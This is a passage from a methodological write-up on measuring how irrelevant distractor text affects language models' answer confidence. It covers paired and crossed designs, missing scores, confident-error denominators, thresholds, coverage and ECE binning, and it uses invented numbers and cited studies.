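Agreement between runs can be measured without token probabilities, and it avoids the inflated confidence that reasoning causes if the model reasons afresh in each run. Welch and colleagues found that agreement remained reliable when models reasoned, and often improved.

The weakness of using agreement between runs is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If the clean version produces 24 in 7 of 10 runs and the distractor version produces 27 in 9 of 10, agreement has risen from 0.7 to 0.9 while the answer has gone from right to wrong. This counts as a high-confidence error by this measure, but it only shows that the model is consistent. The model might still give 27 a low probability if asked.

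In an extreme case from *CaliDist*, agreement among 15 answers from Qwen3 8B had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 on four classification tasks, barely better than chance. On one of these tasks, its ECE and its Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 or 0) were both 0.401. We would see these values if the model gave the same answer every time on nearly every question and was wrong on 40% of them.

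Agreement is also noisy with few runs. If a model gives an answer 80% of the time, that answer will appear in at least 9 of 10 runs about 38% of the time, passing a 0.9 threshold by luck. Both versions need the same number of runs and the same rule for treating "27" and "27 tulips" as one answer.

### Separating the answer from the rating

A distractor can change a model's confidence in two ways. It can lead the model to a different answer, to which the model may assign higher or lower confidence, or it can change the confidence the model assigns to the same answer. An ordinary paired test does not separate these two effects.

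A crossed design separates them. The researcher first collects an answer to each version of the question. They then show each answer to the model in a new conversation, once with the distractor in the prompt and once without, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The figures below are invented averages for questions where the distractor turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| Answer collected | Confidence requested | Mean confidence | What the cell measures |
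|---|---|---|---|
| Without distractor | Without distractor | 0.90 | The baseline |
| Without distractor | With distractor | 0.88 | How the distractor affects the rating of an answer it did not influence |
| With distractor | Without distractor | 0.60 | How convincing the new answer is once the distractor is gone |
| With distractor | With distractor | 0.92 | Confidence in the new answer under the conditions that produced it |

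An ordinary paired test would include only the first and last rows and would show a 0.02 rise in confidence. The other rows show that switching to the wrong answer lowered confidence by 0.30, and restoring the distractor raised it by 0.32. In this case, rating the answer without the distractor would catch many of the errors. If the third row had also been 0.92, removing the distractor would not have helped, because the model would have rated the wrong answer just as highly without it.

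The distractor also lowers the clean answer's rating by 0.02 and raises the new answer's by 0.32. Averaging these effects would hide that the distractor mainly raises the rating of the error it caused. The researcher should also analyse changed answers separately, because if only 10% of answers changed, the 0.30 drop would shrink to 0.03 in an average over all questions. Answer changes between two clean runs are again a useful baseline.

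Showing the model its reasoning along with its answer can reintroduce the distractor, because the reasoning may mention the brother's age. Showing only the final answer avoids this. The prompt should also attribute the answer to the same source in every cell, because a chat model is more confident in its own answer than in the same answer from a user, according to research cited in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026).

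Several studies have used parts of this design. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a usable prompt, which shows the model a question and its previous answer and asks it to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructed models to write false answers, then asked them to rate those answers in a new conversation without that instruction. The closest precedent is *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which placed the same unfinished reasoning in prompts with and without additional context and asked the model for its confidence in each case. On average, confidence was higher with the additional context. This suggests that context can raise confidence without changing what the model is rating, although the models rated partial solutions rather than final answers.

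A model may rate an answer it is shown differently from one it has just produced. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on a model's internal state just before it answered didn't affect its stated confidence, which seemed to depend on a later evaluation of how well the answer fitted the question. A model can presumably repeat that evaluation in a new conversation, so the two ratings may be similar. To check, the researcher can compare the last cell with the confidence that the model stated in the original conversation.

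### Refusals and missing scores

Models sometimes refuse to answer, or give an answer but no readable confidence. Small changes to a prompt can make this much more common. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave readable scores for less than 5% of items on three of five datasets under one paraphrase of the prompt. In *Not One Belief*, 96% of Qwen3's truncated responses had no readable score because the model put its confidence inside its reasoning. A distractor could plausibly also make missing scores more common.

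Dropping items without readable confidence scores can reverse a result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in both versions, getting 80 right in the clean version and 70 in the distractor version. All the clean answers have readable scores, but 20 of the distractor answers don't, and 16 of those 20 are wrong. The model got 12 of the same 20 questions right in the clean version.

| Items included | Clean accuracy | Distractor accuracy | Apparent change in points |
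|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Every response with a readable score | 80% | 82.5% | +2.5 |
| The 80 questions with readable scores in both versions | 85% | 82.5% | −2.5 |

Dropping unreadable responses makes the distractor look helpful. Keeping only questions with readable responses both with and without the distractor correctly shows that it does harm, but underestimates the effect by three-quarters because this discards the questions that the distractor harmed most.

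Missing scores also affect the measured rate of high-confidence errors. Say there were 10 such errors in the clean version and 6 among the 80 readable distractor responses. The rate seems to fall from 10% to 7.5%. But any of the 16 wrong distractor responses without a score could also have been highly confident, so the true distractor rate is between 6% and 22%, and we can't tell from the data whether the rate rose or fell.

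The following rules, fixed before the experiment, prevent most of this:

- Keep every question in the total, and report refusals and missing scores separately for each version.
- Count a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, but not as a high-confidence error, since the model didn't assert anything false.
- If the answer is readable and the score isn't, grade the answer and ask for the score again, with the same number of attempts in both versions.
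- Repeat calls that fail for technical reasons or hit the length limit, again using the same rule for both versions.
- If a score is still missing, leave it blank instead of entering 0 or 0.5, and give the lowest and highest possible high-confidence error rates.
- Calculate ECE and AUROC on questions with scores in both versions, and state how many questions this excludes and how accuracy changed on them.

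*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* excluded 86 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions from all its experiments because Gemini 2.5 Flash returned a refusal error on them. Excluding a question from every condition is fairer than excluding it from only one, but the results then apply only to the remaining 914 questions, which may differ from the excluded ones in difficulty or subject.

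### Scores based on reactions to other claims

That paper also introduces DINCO (2025), one of two methods that calculate confidence from how a model responds to other claims. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that models tend to accept whatever claim they are given when they know little about the subject. For example, a model might give 60% confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that the same actor was born in 1990. The two figures should add up to no more than 100%, because the claims can't both be true.

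DINCO has the model answer the question, generate several alternative answers (the paper's "distractors") and rate its confidence in each answer, including the original, in a separate prompt. It then divides the original answer's rating by the total of all the ratings, or by 1 if the total is less than 1. If the original answer is 27 and the model rates 27 at 0.9, 24 at 0.6 and 21 at 0.3, the total is 1.8 and the adjusted score is 0.5. A second, smaller model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer. DINCO also has the model answer the question several times, and averages the adjusted score with the share of those answers that match the original. If 4 of 5 answers were 27, the result is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2, or 0.65.

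Dividing a model's confidence in an answer by its total confidence in that answer and its competitors can produce a better score. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.240 with P(True) to 0.097 with DINCO, and AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.879. But the division can also hide the effect of irrelevant text. If that text raises the model's confidence in each of two competing answers from 0.6 to 0.9, the adjusted score for each stays at 0.5.

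*CaliDist*, by Jawad and Caragea, uses reactions to added text instead. It records the model's answer and confidence, then repeats the question with text that favours each of the other possible answers. It calculates two quantities:

- μ, the share of repeats in which the answer changed, with each change weighted by the model's confidence in the new answer
- δ, the absolute difference between the original confidence and the average confidence over the repeats

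A reliability score, (1 − μ) / δ, then determines how far to reduce the original confidence. In one of the paper's examples, a model starts at 0.9 and mostly keeps its answer (μ = 0.1), but its average confidence falls to 0.4 (δ = 0.5). Its reliability is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. An S-shaped curve converts this into a multiplier of 0.45, which gives a final confidence of 0.41.

Much of the added text is misleading rather than irrelevant, such as a statement that Wikipedia supports a wrong answer. A model that resists such claims might still be distracted by an irrelevant detail like the brother's age, and the reverse is also possible.

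The method also sets the curve using questions with known answers, so some of its improvement may come from learning how accurate the model is on that task. The paper reports that average ECE fell from 23% to 7%. On one paraphrase-detection task with Llama 3.1 8B, the model's raw probabilities had an ECE of 13.5%, which a standard correction fitted to 200 labelled examples reduced to 3.7%. For the same model, task and style of added text, the paper gives CaliDist's ECE as 2.5% in one table and 7.0% in another, so it's unclear whether CaliDist beat the standard correction there.

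Neither DINCO nor CaliDist can replace the model's ordinary confidence in a paired test. Researchers estimate both scores from many responses, and a user who sends a single prompt never sees them. CaliDist would also make the comparison partly circular, because its score for the clean version already includes a penalty for how the model reacted to added text.

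## Counting confident errors that the accuracy drop hides

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, each in a clean version and a distractor version, and asks for its confidence with each answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only one of three confidence levels. All the figures are invented.

| Confidence | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Distractor, right | Distractor, wrong |
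|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 475 | 25 | 550 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 225 | 75 | 165 | 85 |
| 0.55 | 110 | 90 | 65 | 35 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 780 | 220 |

Accuracy falls only from 81% to 78%, but the number of wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 rises from 25 to 100. The accuracy drop hides this increase because some answers change from wrong to right, offsetting others that change from right to wrong, and because some answers that were already wrong become more confident.

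### Flips in both directions

Matching the two versions of each question shows how the 3-point drop came about in the invented data:

| | Right with distractor | Wrong with distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Right in clean version | 740 | 70 |
| Wrong in clean version | 40 | 150 |

The distractor turned 70 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, so 110 pairs flipped, but the number of right answers fell by only 30. The same accuracy figures could result from as few as 30 flips, all from right to wrong, or as many as 410, with 220 right answers turning wrong and all 190 wrong answers turning right.

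Compressing a model, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits, can produce the same near-cancellation. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, 2024) compared compressed models with the originals on seven sets of test questions. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Like the table above, their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

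Slightly damaging a model can correct many of its wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues explain that a slight disturbance can swap the model's top two options when their probabilities are close. For one Llama 2 model, the average gap between these probabilities was 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One form of compression changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became correct. The invented data have a similar pattern, in which 9% of right answers became wrong and 21% of wrong answers became right.

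If distractors act in the same way, most flips should happen on questions where the model was nearly undecided. A good confidence score would be low on those questions, so the new errors would be fairly easy to catch. Checking this requires the model's confidence in each new error, which a count of flips doesn't include.

Some flips would occur without any distractor. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), a method that saves memory while a model runs changed 63 wrong answers to right and 61 right answers to wrong. Sending the original model the same requests in a different order produced about half as many flips.

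### Where the new confident errors come from

A high-confidence error is a wrong answer whose confidence is at or above a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 0.9, only the wrong answers in the 0.95 row of the invented data qualify. The pairs show where they come from:

| Clean version | Distractor version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence error | High-confidence error | 15 |
| High-confidence error | Right, or wrong with lower confidence | 10 |
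| Right | High-confidence error | 50 |
| Wrong with lower confidence | High-confidence error | 35 |

Of the 100 high-confidence errors in the distractor version, 85 are new. The model answered 50 of those 85 questions correctly in the clean version, so these 50 errors lower accuracy, but the 40 answers that improved offset much of the loss.

The other 35 don't affect accuracy or count as flips, because the model was wrong in both versions. A researcher who recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong couldn't find them, however many questions or repeated runs the experiment included. But they matter to anyone who relies on the confidence score, because a person would have checked these answers without the irrelevant context, and now nobody will.

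To see how much this could cost, suppose the 1,000 questions are orders at the nursery from the first section, and the nursery checks only orders with a confidence below 0.9. Suppose also that each check costs $2 and always catches an error, and that shipping a wrong order costs $20.

| | Shipped unchecked | Cost of wrong orders | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 500 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
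| Distractor | 650 | $2,000 | $700 | $2,700 |

Checking every order would cost the nursery $2,000. Using the confidence score instead saves $500 on clean prompts. With the distractor, using the score costs $700 more than checking every order, even though accuracy has fallen by only 3 points.

### Three denominators

"The rate of high-confidence errors" can mean three different things, depending on what the researcher divides by. The invented data give these values:

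| Measure | Clean | Distractor | What it tells a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all items | 25/1,000 = 2.5% | 100/1,000 = 10.0% | How often a question will get a confident wrong answer |
| Error rate among confident answers | 25/500 = 5.0% | 100/650 = 15.4% | How risky it is to trust a confident answer |
| Share of errors that are confident | 25/190 = 13.2% | 100/220 = 45.5% | How many of the errors a confidence filter will miss |

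Counting high-confidence errors as a share of all items is most convenient for a paired test, because both versions have the same 1,000 questions in the denominator. "High-confidence error rate" here means this share unless the text names another denominator. The weakness of this measure is that it also falls when a model becomes less willing to answer.

*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tests GPT-4.1 mini on 532 yes-or-no questions about factual subjects. When the model had to answer, it was confidently wrong on 21.1% of them. When a cautious prompt allowed it to decline, the figure fell to 2.8%, but it answered only 42.7% of the questions. As a share of the questions it answered, confident errors fell from 21.1% to 6.6%, so declining to answer explains only part of the improvement. A distractor that made a model decline more often could lower its rate of confident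 errors in the same way while making the model less useful.

The error rate among confident answers matters to someone who sees only those answers, but the distractor changes which answers are in the group. In the invented data, the 650 confident answers in the distractor version include at least 150 that were less confident in the clean version. A higher error rate could mean that the distractor made already confident answers wrong, or that it added harder questions to the group. Only a comparison of the matched pairs can distinguish these explanations.

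The share of errors that are confident can rise without any new confident errors. Correcting all 90 wrong answers in the clean version's 0.55 row, and changing nothing else, would improve the model but raise the share from 13% (25 of 190) to 25% (25 of 100). The share still helps in judging whether low confidence is a useful sign of an error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that for OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, the highest confidence band contained more errors than any other band, and also more correct decisions.

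Papers don't always make the denominator clear. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, put 60 contract-law cases to three chatbots and counted wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. The abstract calls the result a percentage "of incorrect verdicts", which sounds like a share of errors, but the formula divides by all 60 cases. The counts in the paper allow both calculations:

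| System | Errors | Confident errors | Share of all cases | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 57% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 64% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 100% |

All of Meta AI's wrong answers were confident, but someone who read its 31.7% as a share of its errors would conclude that about two-thirds of them were less confident. The simplest way to prevent this misreading is to publish four counts for each version: confident and right, confident and wrong, less confident and right, and less confident and wrong. Readers can then work out any of the three rates.

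### Confident errors in a clinical study

Rates with different denominators can also move in opposite directions. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its main safety measure, the Unsafe Confident Error Rate, is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

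In one experiment, they removed the correct option from each question and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted any other choice as an error. The last column of this table follows from the published rates:

| Model | Options offered | Error rate | Confident errors, share of all questions | Confident errors, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
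| GPT-4o | Original | 21.6% | 18.0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | Correct one removed | 61.8% | 42.8% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | Original | 17.2% | 3.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | Correct one removed | 80.8% | 18.6% | 23% |

For GPT-4o, confident errors more than doubled as a share of all questions but fell slightly as a share of errors, because total errors grew even faster. A paper could accurately describe these results as either a large rise in confident errors or a small improvement in the model's awareness of its errors. The measure also affects how models compare. With the correct option removed, GPT-5 made more errors than GPT-4o but fewer than half as many confident ones.

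These results aren't evidence about distractors, because the experiment removed information and changed which answer was correct. A second experiment added text to the questions without changing the correct answers, but the text consisted of warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Such a warning is relevant because it is a reason to be less confident.

The warnings show that confident errors can fall even when accuracy gets worse. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.2%, while its confident errors fell from 24.8% of all questions to 16.2%. The paper concludes that warnings did not meaningfully reduce confidence in any model. That fairly describes GPT-4o-mini's average confidence, which fell from 0.90 to 0.86, but it is a less accurate description of the one-third drop in confident errors. A small change in average confidence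 can greatly change the number of confident errors if many answers had a confidence close to the threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold comes from what someone will do with the answers. The nursery should ship an order unchecked if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of a check. If confidence equals the chance of being right, that gives:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an error)

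With the costs above, this is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. If an error cost 100 times as much as a check, it would be 0.99. The formula fails when confidence no longer matches accuracy, which is why the nursery lost money on the distractor version.

Many studies aren't designed for a particular use, so their thresholds are set largely by convention. Okutomi uses a fixed cut-off of 0.8 and says it was not optimised. Tahermazandarani and colleagues also use 0.8, John and colleagues use 9 out of 10, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) treats errors with a confidence of 0.95 or more as near-certain. Rates based on different thresholds aren't comparable, even when the papers use the same denominator.

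In the invented data, the choice of threshold changes the size of the apparent effect considerably:

| Threshold | Clean | Distractor | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 10.0% | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 10.0% | 18.5% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 19.0% | 22.0% | 3.0 | 1.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, every answer counts as confident, so the rate is the ordinary error rate. At 0.96, no answer would count, so the distractor would seem harmless. A researcher who picked the threshold after seeing this table could report that confident errors had quadrupled or that they had less than doubled. Picking the threshold with the largest change would also tend to select one where chance had exaggerated the effect. The researcher should therefore fix the threshold before running the experiment or choose it using separate questions.

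Separate questions used to choose the confidence threshold need to resemble the ones in the test. *CAMEL* (2026) used a threshold to decide when a model that judges other models' answers should reconsider its first verdict, and the best threshold differed between benchmarks.

Confidence scores cluster at round numbers, so researchers should report other thresholds alongside the main one and state whether the count includes scores equal to the threshold. The formula in the clinical study includes these scores, but the paper's discussion of the results defines unsafe answers as those "greater than 0.8".

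A result that holds at confidence thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 is more convincing than a result that holds at only one. The number of answers above each threshold should accompany the error rates. For example, *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), in which models predict benchmark scores, plots the error at each threshold together with the share of predictions that remain.

### Fixed threshold or fixed coverage

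That share is called coverage, the proportion of items answered when answers below the threshold are withheld. In the invented data, a threshold of 0.9 gives coverage of 50% on the clean version and 65% on the distractor version. Part of the rise in confident errors therefore comes from the model being confident more often.

The researcher can instead keep coverage fixed and let the confidence threshold vary, comparing errors among the 500 most confident answers from each version. In the clean version, those 500 answers include 25 errors. In the distractor version, 650 answers tie at 0.95, and 500 drawn from them at random would include about 77 errors on average.

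| Comparison | Clean errors | Distractor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at 0.9 | 25 of 500 answers | 100 of 650 answers |
| Coverage fixed at 50% | 25 of 500 answers | About 77 of 500 answers |

About 52 of the 75 additional errors would remain if the number of answers passing the threshold had not changed. The other 23 occur because 150 more answers pass it.

The two comparisons can give very different results. If a distractor raised the confidence of every answer by 0.1, their order would not change, so the top 500 would contain the same errors. But more answers would pass a fixed threshold, which could add many confident errors.

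A fixed threshold is the better test of a system that is already running, since the system's cut-off stays the same when a prompt contains irrelevant context. Fixed coverage suits a team that can check only a certain number of answers and wants to check the least confident ones. It also shows whether moving the cut-off could undo the harm from irrelevant context. But fixing coverage on the distractor version alone slightly overstates the system's performance, because in practice prompts with and without irrelevant context arrive together and one cut-off has to work for both.

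Some methods set a limit on the error rate instead. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as choosing a threshold that meets this limit while answering as many questions as possible. With a 5% limit, the model in the invented data could answer 500 of the clean questions but none of the distractor questions, because even its most confident group of answers to those is wrong 15.4% of the time. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) accounts for such differences by defining the error rate among answered questions separately for each data distribution.

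### Flips under meaningless text in current models

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (*The Illusion of Robustness*, 2026) provide the best evidence that stable accuracy can hide large changes in individual answers when the added text is irrelevant. Before each question, they put a message of about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk". They removed strings that resembled common English words, so the text could hardly contain a hint or contradict the question.

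They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They turned reasoning off, or used the lowest setting if a model didn't allow that. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten random texts.

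For each question *i*, the researchers calculated the change in the chance of a right answer:

Δᵢ = share of right answers with added text − share of right answers without it

They then summarised the changes over all *N* questions in two ways. Instability (INS) is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the tenth of questions that got worse by the most. If *m* is a tenth of *N*, rounded up, then:

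WTD = −(sum of the *m* lowest values of Δᵢ) / m

Suppose that one question goes from 90% right to 50% and another goes from 40% to 80%. The average change is zero, but INS is 40 points. Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of each chance, so the researchers subtract the amount they would expect from noise. These are the adjusted results for MMLU-Pro:

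| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change in points | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
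| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

For gpt-5.4, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average but by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Gains and losses cancelled out most clearly for gpt-4.1, whose average accuracy didn't change although its worst tenth lost 19.7 points. The largest loss in the worst tenth was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, where its average accuracy fell by 3.0 points.

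Average accuracy wasn't always stable. With the random text, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA. Low instability can also be misleading. INS was only 1.0 for gpt-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model got just 3.8% of the questions right without the random text, so it had few correct answers to lose.

Some of the changes involved very simple steps. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, gpt-5.4 eventually chose 20 without the added text, but wrote that 11 + 9 is 19 with it. On a question about the lowest price at which a saw maker avoids a short-term loss, it wrongly included overheads without the added text but answered correctly with it. A model classified the errors on the MMLU-Pro questions where gpt-5.4 got much worse, and attributed 62% of those errors to faulty calculation.

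The affected questions differed from model to model. On both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, where 1 would mean that the same questions got better and worse for both. Noise doesn't explain this, because each model's changes were fairly consistent from one half of the runs to the other. A list of questions where distractors hurt one model would therefore be of little use for testing another.

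It was also hard to predict which questions a given model would get wrong. Answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Answers tended to change more on questions that a model answered inconsistently without the added text, but the correlation was modest (0.21), and these answers were about as likely to improve as to get worse.

Zhang and colleagues found the same instability with random webpages, random real words and earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark. Even 10 tokens of random letters had some effect. Longer texts generally had a larger effect, and they affected different questions. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step reduced the loss in its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points. For gpt-5.4, a low level of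 reasoning also helped a great deal, but going from medium to high did not reduce WTD further.

INS may understate how much a single distractor matters, because the researchers average the change over the ten random texts before dropping its sign. If five texts helped on a question and the other five hurt by the same amount, the question would count as perfectly stable.

The study measured correctness, not confidence, so it doesn't show how many of the new errors were confident. If a question went from 18 right answers in 20 to 6, the 14 wrong answers might have been identical or varied, and the model's confidence in them might have been high or low. INS and WTD also couldn't detect cases like the 35 answers in the invented data that were already wrong and became confident, because Δᵢ is zero for those questions. For some smaller models, the study used the probability of the correct option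 instead of repeated answers. That doesn't measure confidence when the model chooses a different option, but the probability of the chosen option would, and researchers could get it from the same prompts.

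## Measuring the change in calibration

On the clean questions in the invented data, the model is perfectly calibrated. It is right on 95% of the answers it gives at 0.95 confidence, 75% of those at 0.75 and 55% of those at 0.55. With the distractor, these shares become 85%, 66% and 65%. ECE combines the gaps between confidence and accuracy into one number.

### Calculating ECE

To calculate ECE, a researcher sorts the *N* answers into *M* groups with similar confidence, called bins. If bin *k* has *n*ₖ answers, the formula in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is:

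ECE = sum over the bins of (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *k* − mean confidence in bin *k*|

The invented data have only three confidence levels, so each level can be its own bin. In the clean version, every gap is zero and so is the ECE. The distractor version gives:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Share of answers × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
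| 0.95 | 650 | 550 | 0.846 | +0.104 | 0.0675 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 165 | 0.660 | +0.090 | 0.0225 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 65 | 0.650 | −0.100 | 0.0100 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 0.780 | +0.080 | 0.1000 |

The distractor therefore raises the ECE from 0 to 0.100. Confidence now misses accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with each bin as a point, confidence on the horizontal axis, and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, as all three clean points do. With the distractor, the points at 0.95 and 0.75 drop about 10 and 9 percentage points below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident there. The point at 0.55 rises 10 percentage points above it.

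The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents. The points at 0.55 and 0.95 look equally far from the diagonal, but the first represents 100 answers and the second 650, so the second adds nearly seven times as much to the ECE. Printing the number of answers beside each point solves this.

### Separating confidence from accuracy

ECE ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For this reason, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also report overconfidence, defined as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across their tests of 11 models, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so overconfidence was 9 points.

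In the invented data, the gap is zero in the clean version, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.81. With the distractor, mean confidence rises to 0.86 and accuracy falls to 0.78, so the gap becomes 0.08. The change has two parts:

change in gap = rise in mean confidence + fall in accuracy = 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08

More than half of the change comes from the model becoming more confident, and the rest from it being wrong more often. The ECE of 0.100 doesn't separate these two causes, because it would be the same if the model's confidence had stayed at 0.81 and its accuracy had fallen to 0.71, with a similar drop in every bin.

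ECE is never smaller than the size of the overconfidence gap. Here it is 0.02 larger, because the underconfidence at 0.55 adds 0.01 to the ECE but subtracts 0.01 from the gap.

The next table uses made-up figures to show four ways a distractor could change a model's calibration. For simplicity, the model gives the same confidence for every answer in a version.

| What the distractor does | Clean: confidence, accuracy | Distractor: confidence, accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence gap |
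|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers accuracy only | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0 → 0.10 | 0 → +0.10 |
| Makes an overconfident model less confident | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.20 → 0.10 | +0.20 → +0.10 |
| Lowers the accuracy of an underconfident model | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10 → 0 | −0.10 → 0 |
| Makes an underconfident model overconfident | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.10 → 0.10 | −0.10 → +0.10 |

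In the first row, the ECE gets worse although the model's confidence hasn't changed. Saying that irrelevant text "makes models overconfident" would describe the gap correctly but wrongly suggest that the text raised the model's confidence. In the second and third rows, the ECE improves even though the model makes more mistakes. In the last row, the ECE stays the same even though the model goes from underconfident to overconfident.

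The pattern in the first row may be common. Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on some easy ones. One explanation they discuss is that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. They also built a test that varies the difficulty but keeps the same type of question. The model predicts a person's age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. For the 1-year range, mean confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%.

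A distractor that makes questions harder could therefore widen the overconfidence gap just as any other source of difficulty would. To show that irrelevant text has a separate effect on confidence, a researcher needs to report both parts of the change, not just the total.

### Choosing the bins

Real models use more than three confidence levels, so the researcher has to decide which answers to group together. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers.

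The choice of binning method can change the ECE considerably. Dai and Wang used both methods, each with ten bins, on the same answers to multiple-choice questions on a range of subjects. GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-count bins, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.115 and 0.078. If a researcher used one method for the clean version and the other for the distractor version, the switch alone could change the ECE by more than 0.03. The differences between methods shrank to less than 0.01 when the models rated their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100.

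Wide bins can hide miscalibration because opposite errors cancel. If we put all the distractor answers in the invented data into one bin, the underconfidence at 0.55 offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere, and the ECE falls from 0.100 to 0.080. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that this kind of averaging never makes the calibration error look larger than it is, and at worst can make a badly calibrated model look perfect. When they tested an image classifier with 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

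The ECE also depends on how confidence scores that fall exactly on a bin's edge are assigned. Suppose we divide the invented distractor answers into two bins that meet at 0.75. If the answers at 0.75 go in the lower bin, they share it with the underconfident answers at 0.55, and the ECE is 0.080. If they go in the upper bin, the ECE is 0.100. Language models often give round numbers, which are often bin edges, so a paper should state which bin edge scores go in. Michael and colleagues' formula puts them in the lower bin, but the caption of their reliability diagrams puts them in the upper one. They give a confidence of exactly 1 its own bin, which is sensible for models that often give that score.

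Round numbers also cause problems for equal-count bins. Two equal-count bins work for the clean version of the invented data, with the 500 answers at 0.95 in one and the rest in the other. In the distractor version, 650 answers have a confidence of 0.95, so the boundary splits a group of identical scores, and the ECE could depend on how the software orders them. The bin edges would also differ between the two versions, which might account for some of the change in ECE.

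A paired test therefore works best with the same bin edges for both versions. If the model uses only a few confidence values, each common value can have its own bin, with neighbouring rare values combined. If the scores are more spread out, the researcher can pool the answers from both versions and choose edges that divide the pool roughly equally without splitting tied scores.

### Why small samples exaggerate ECE

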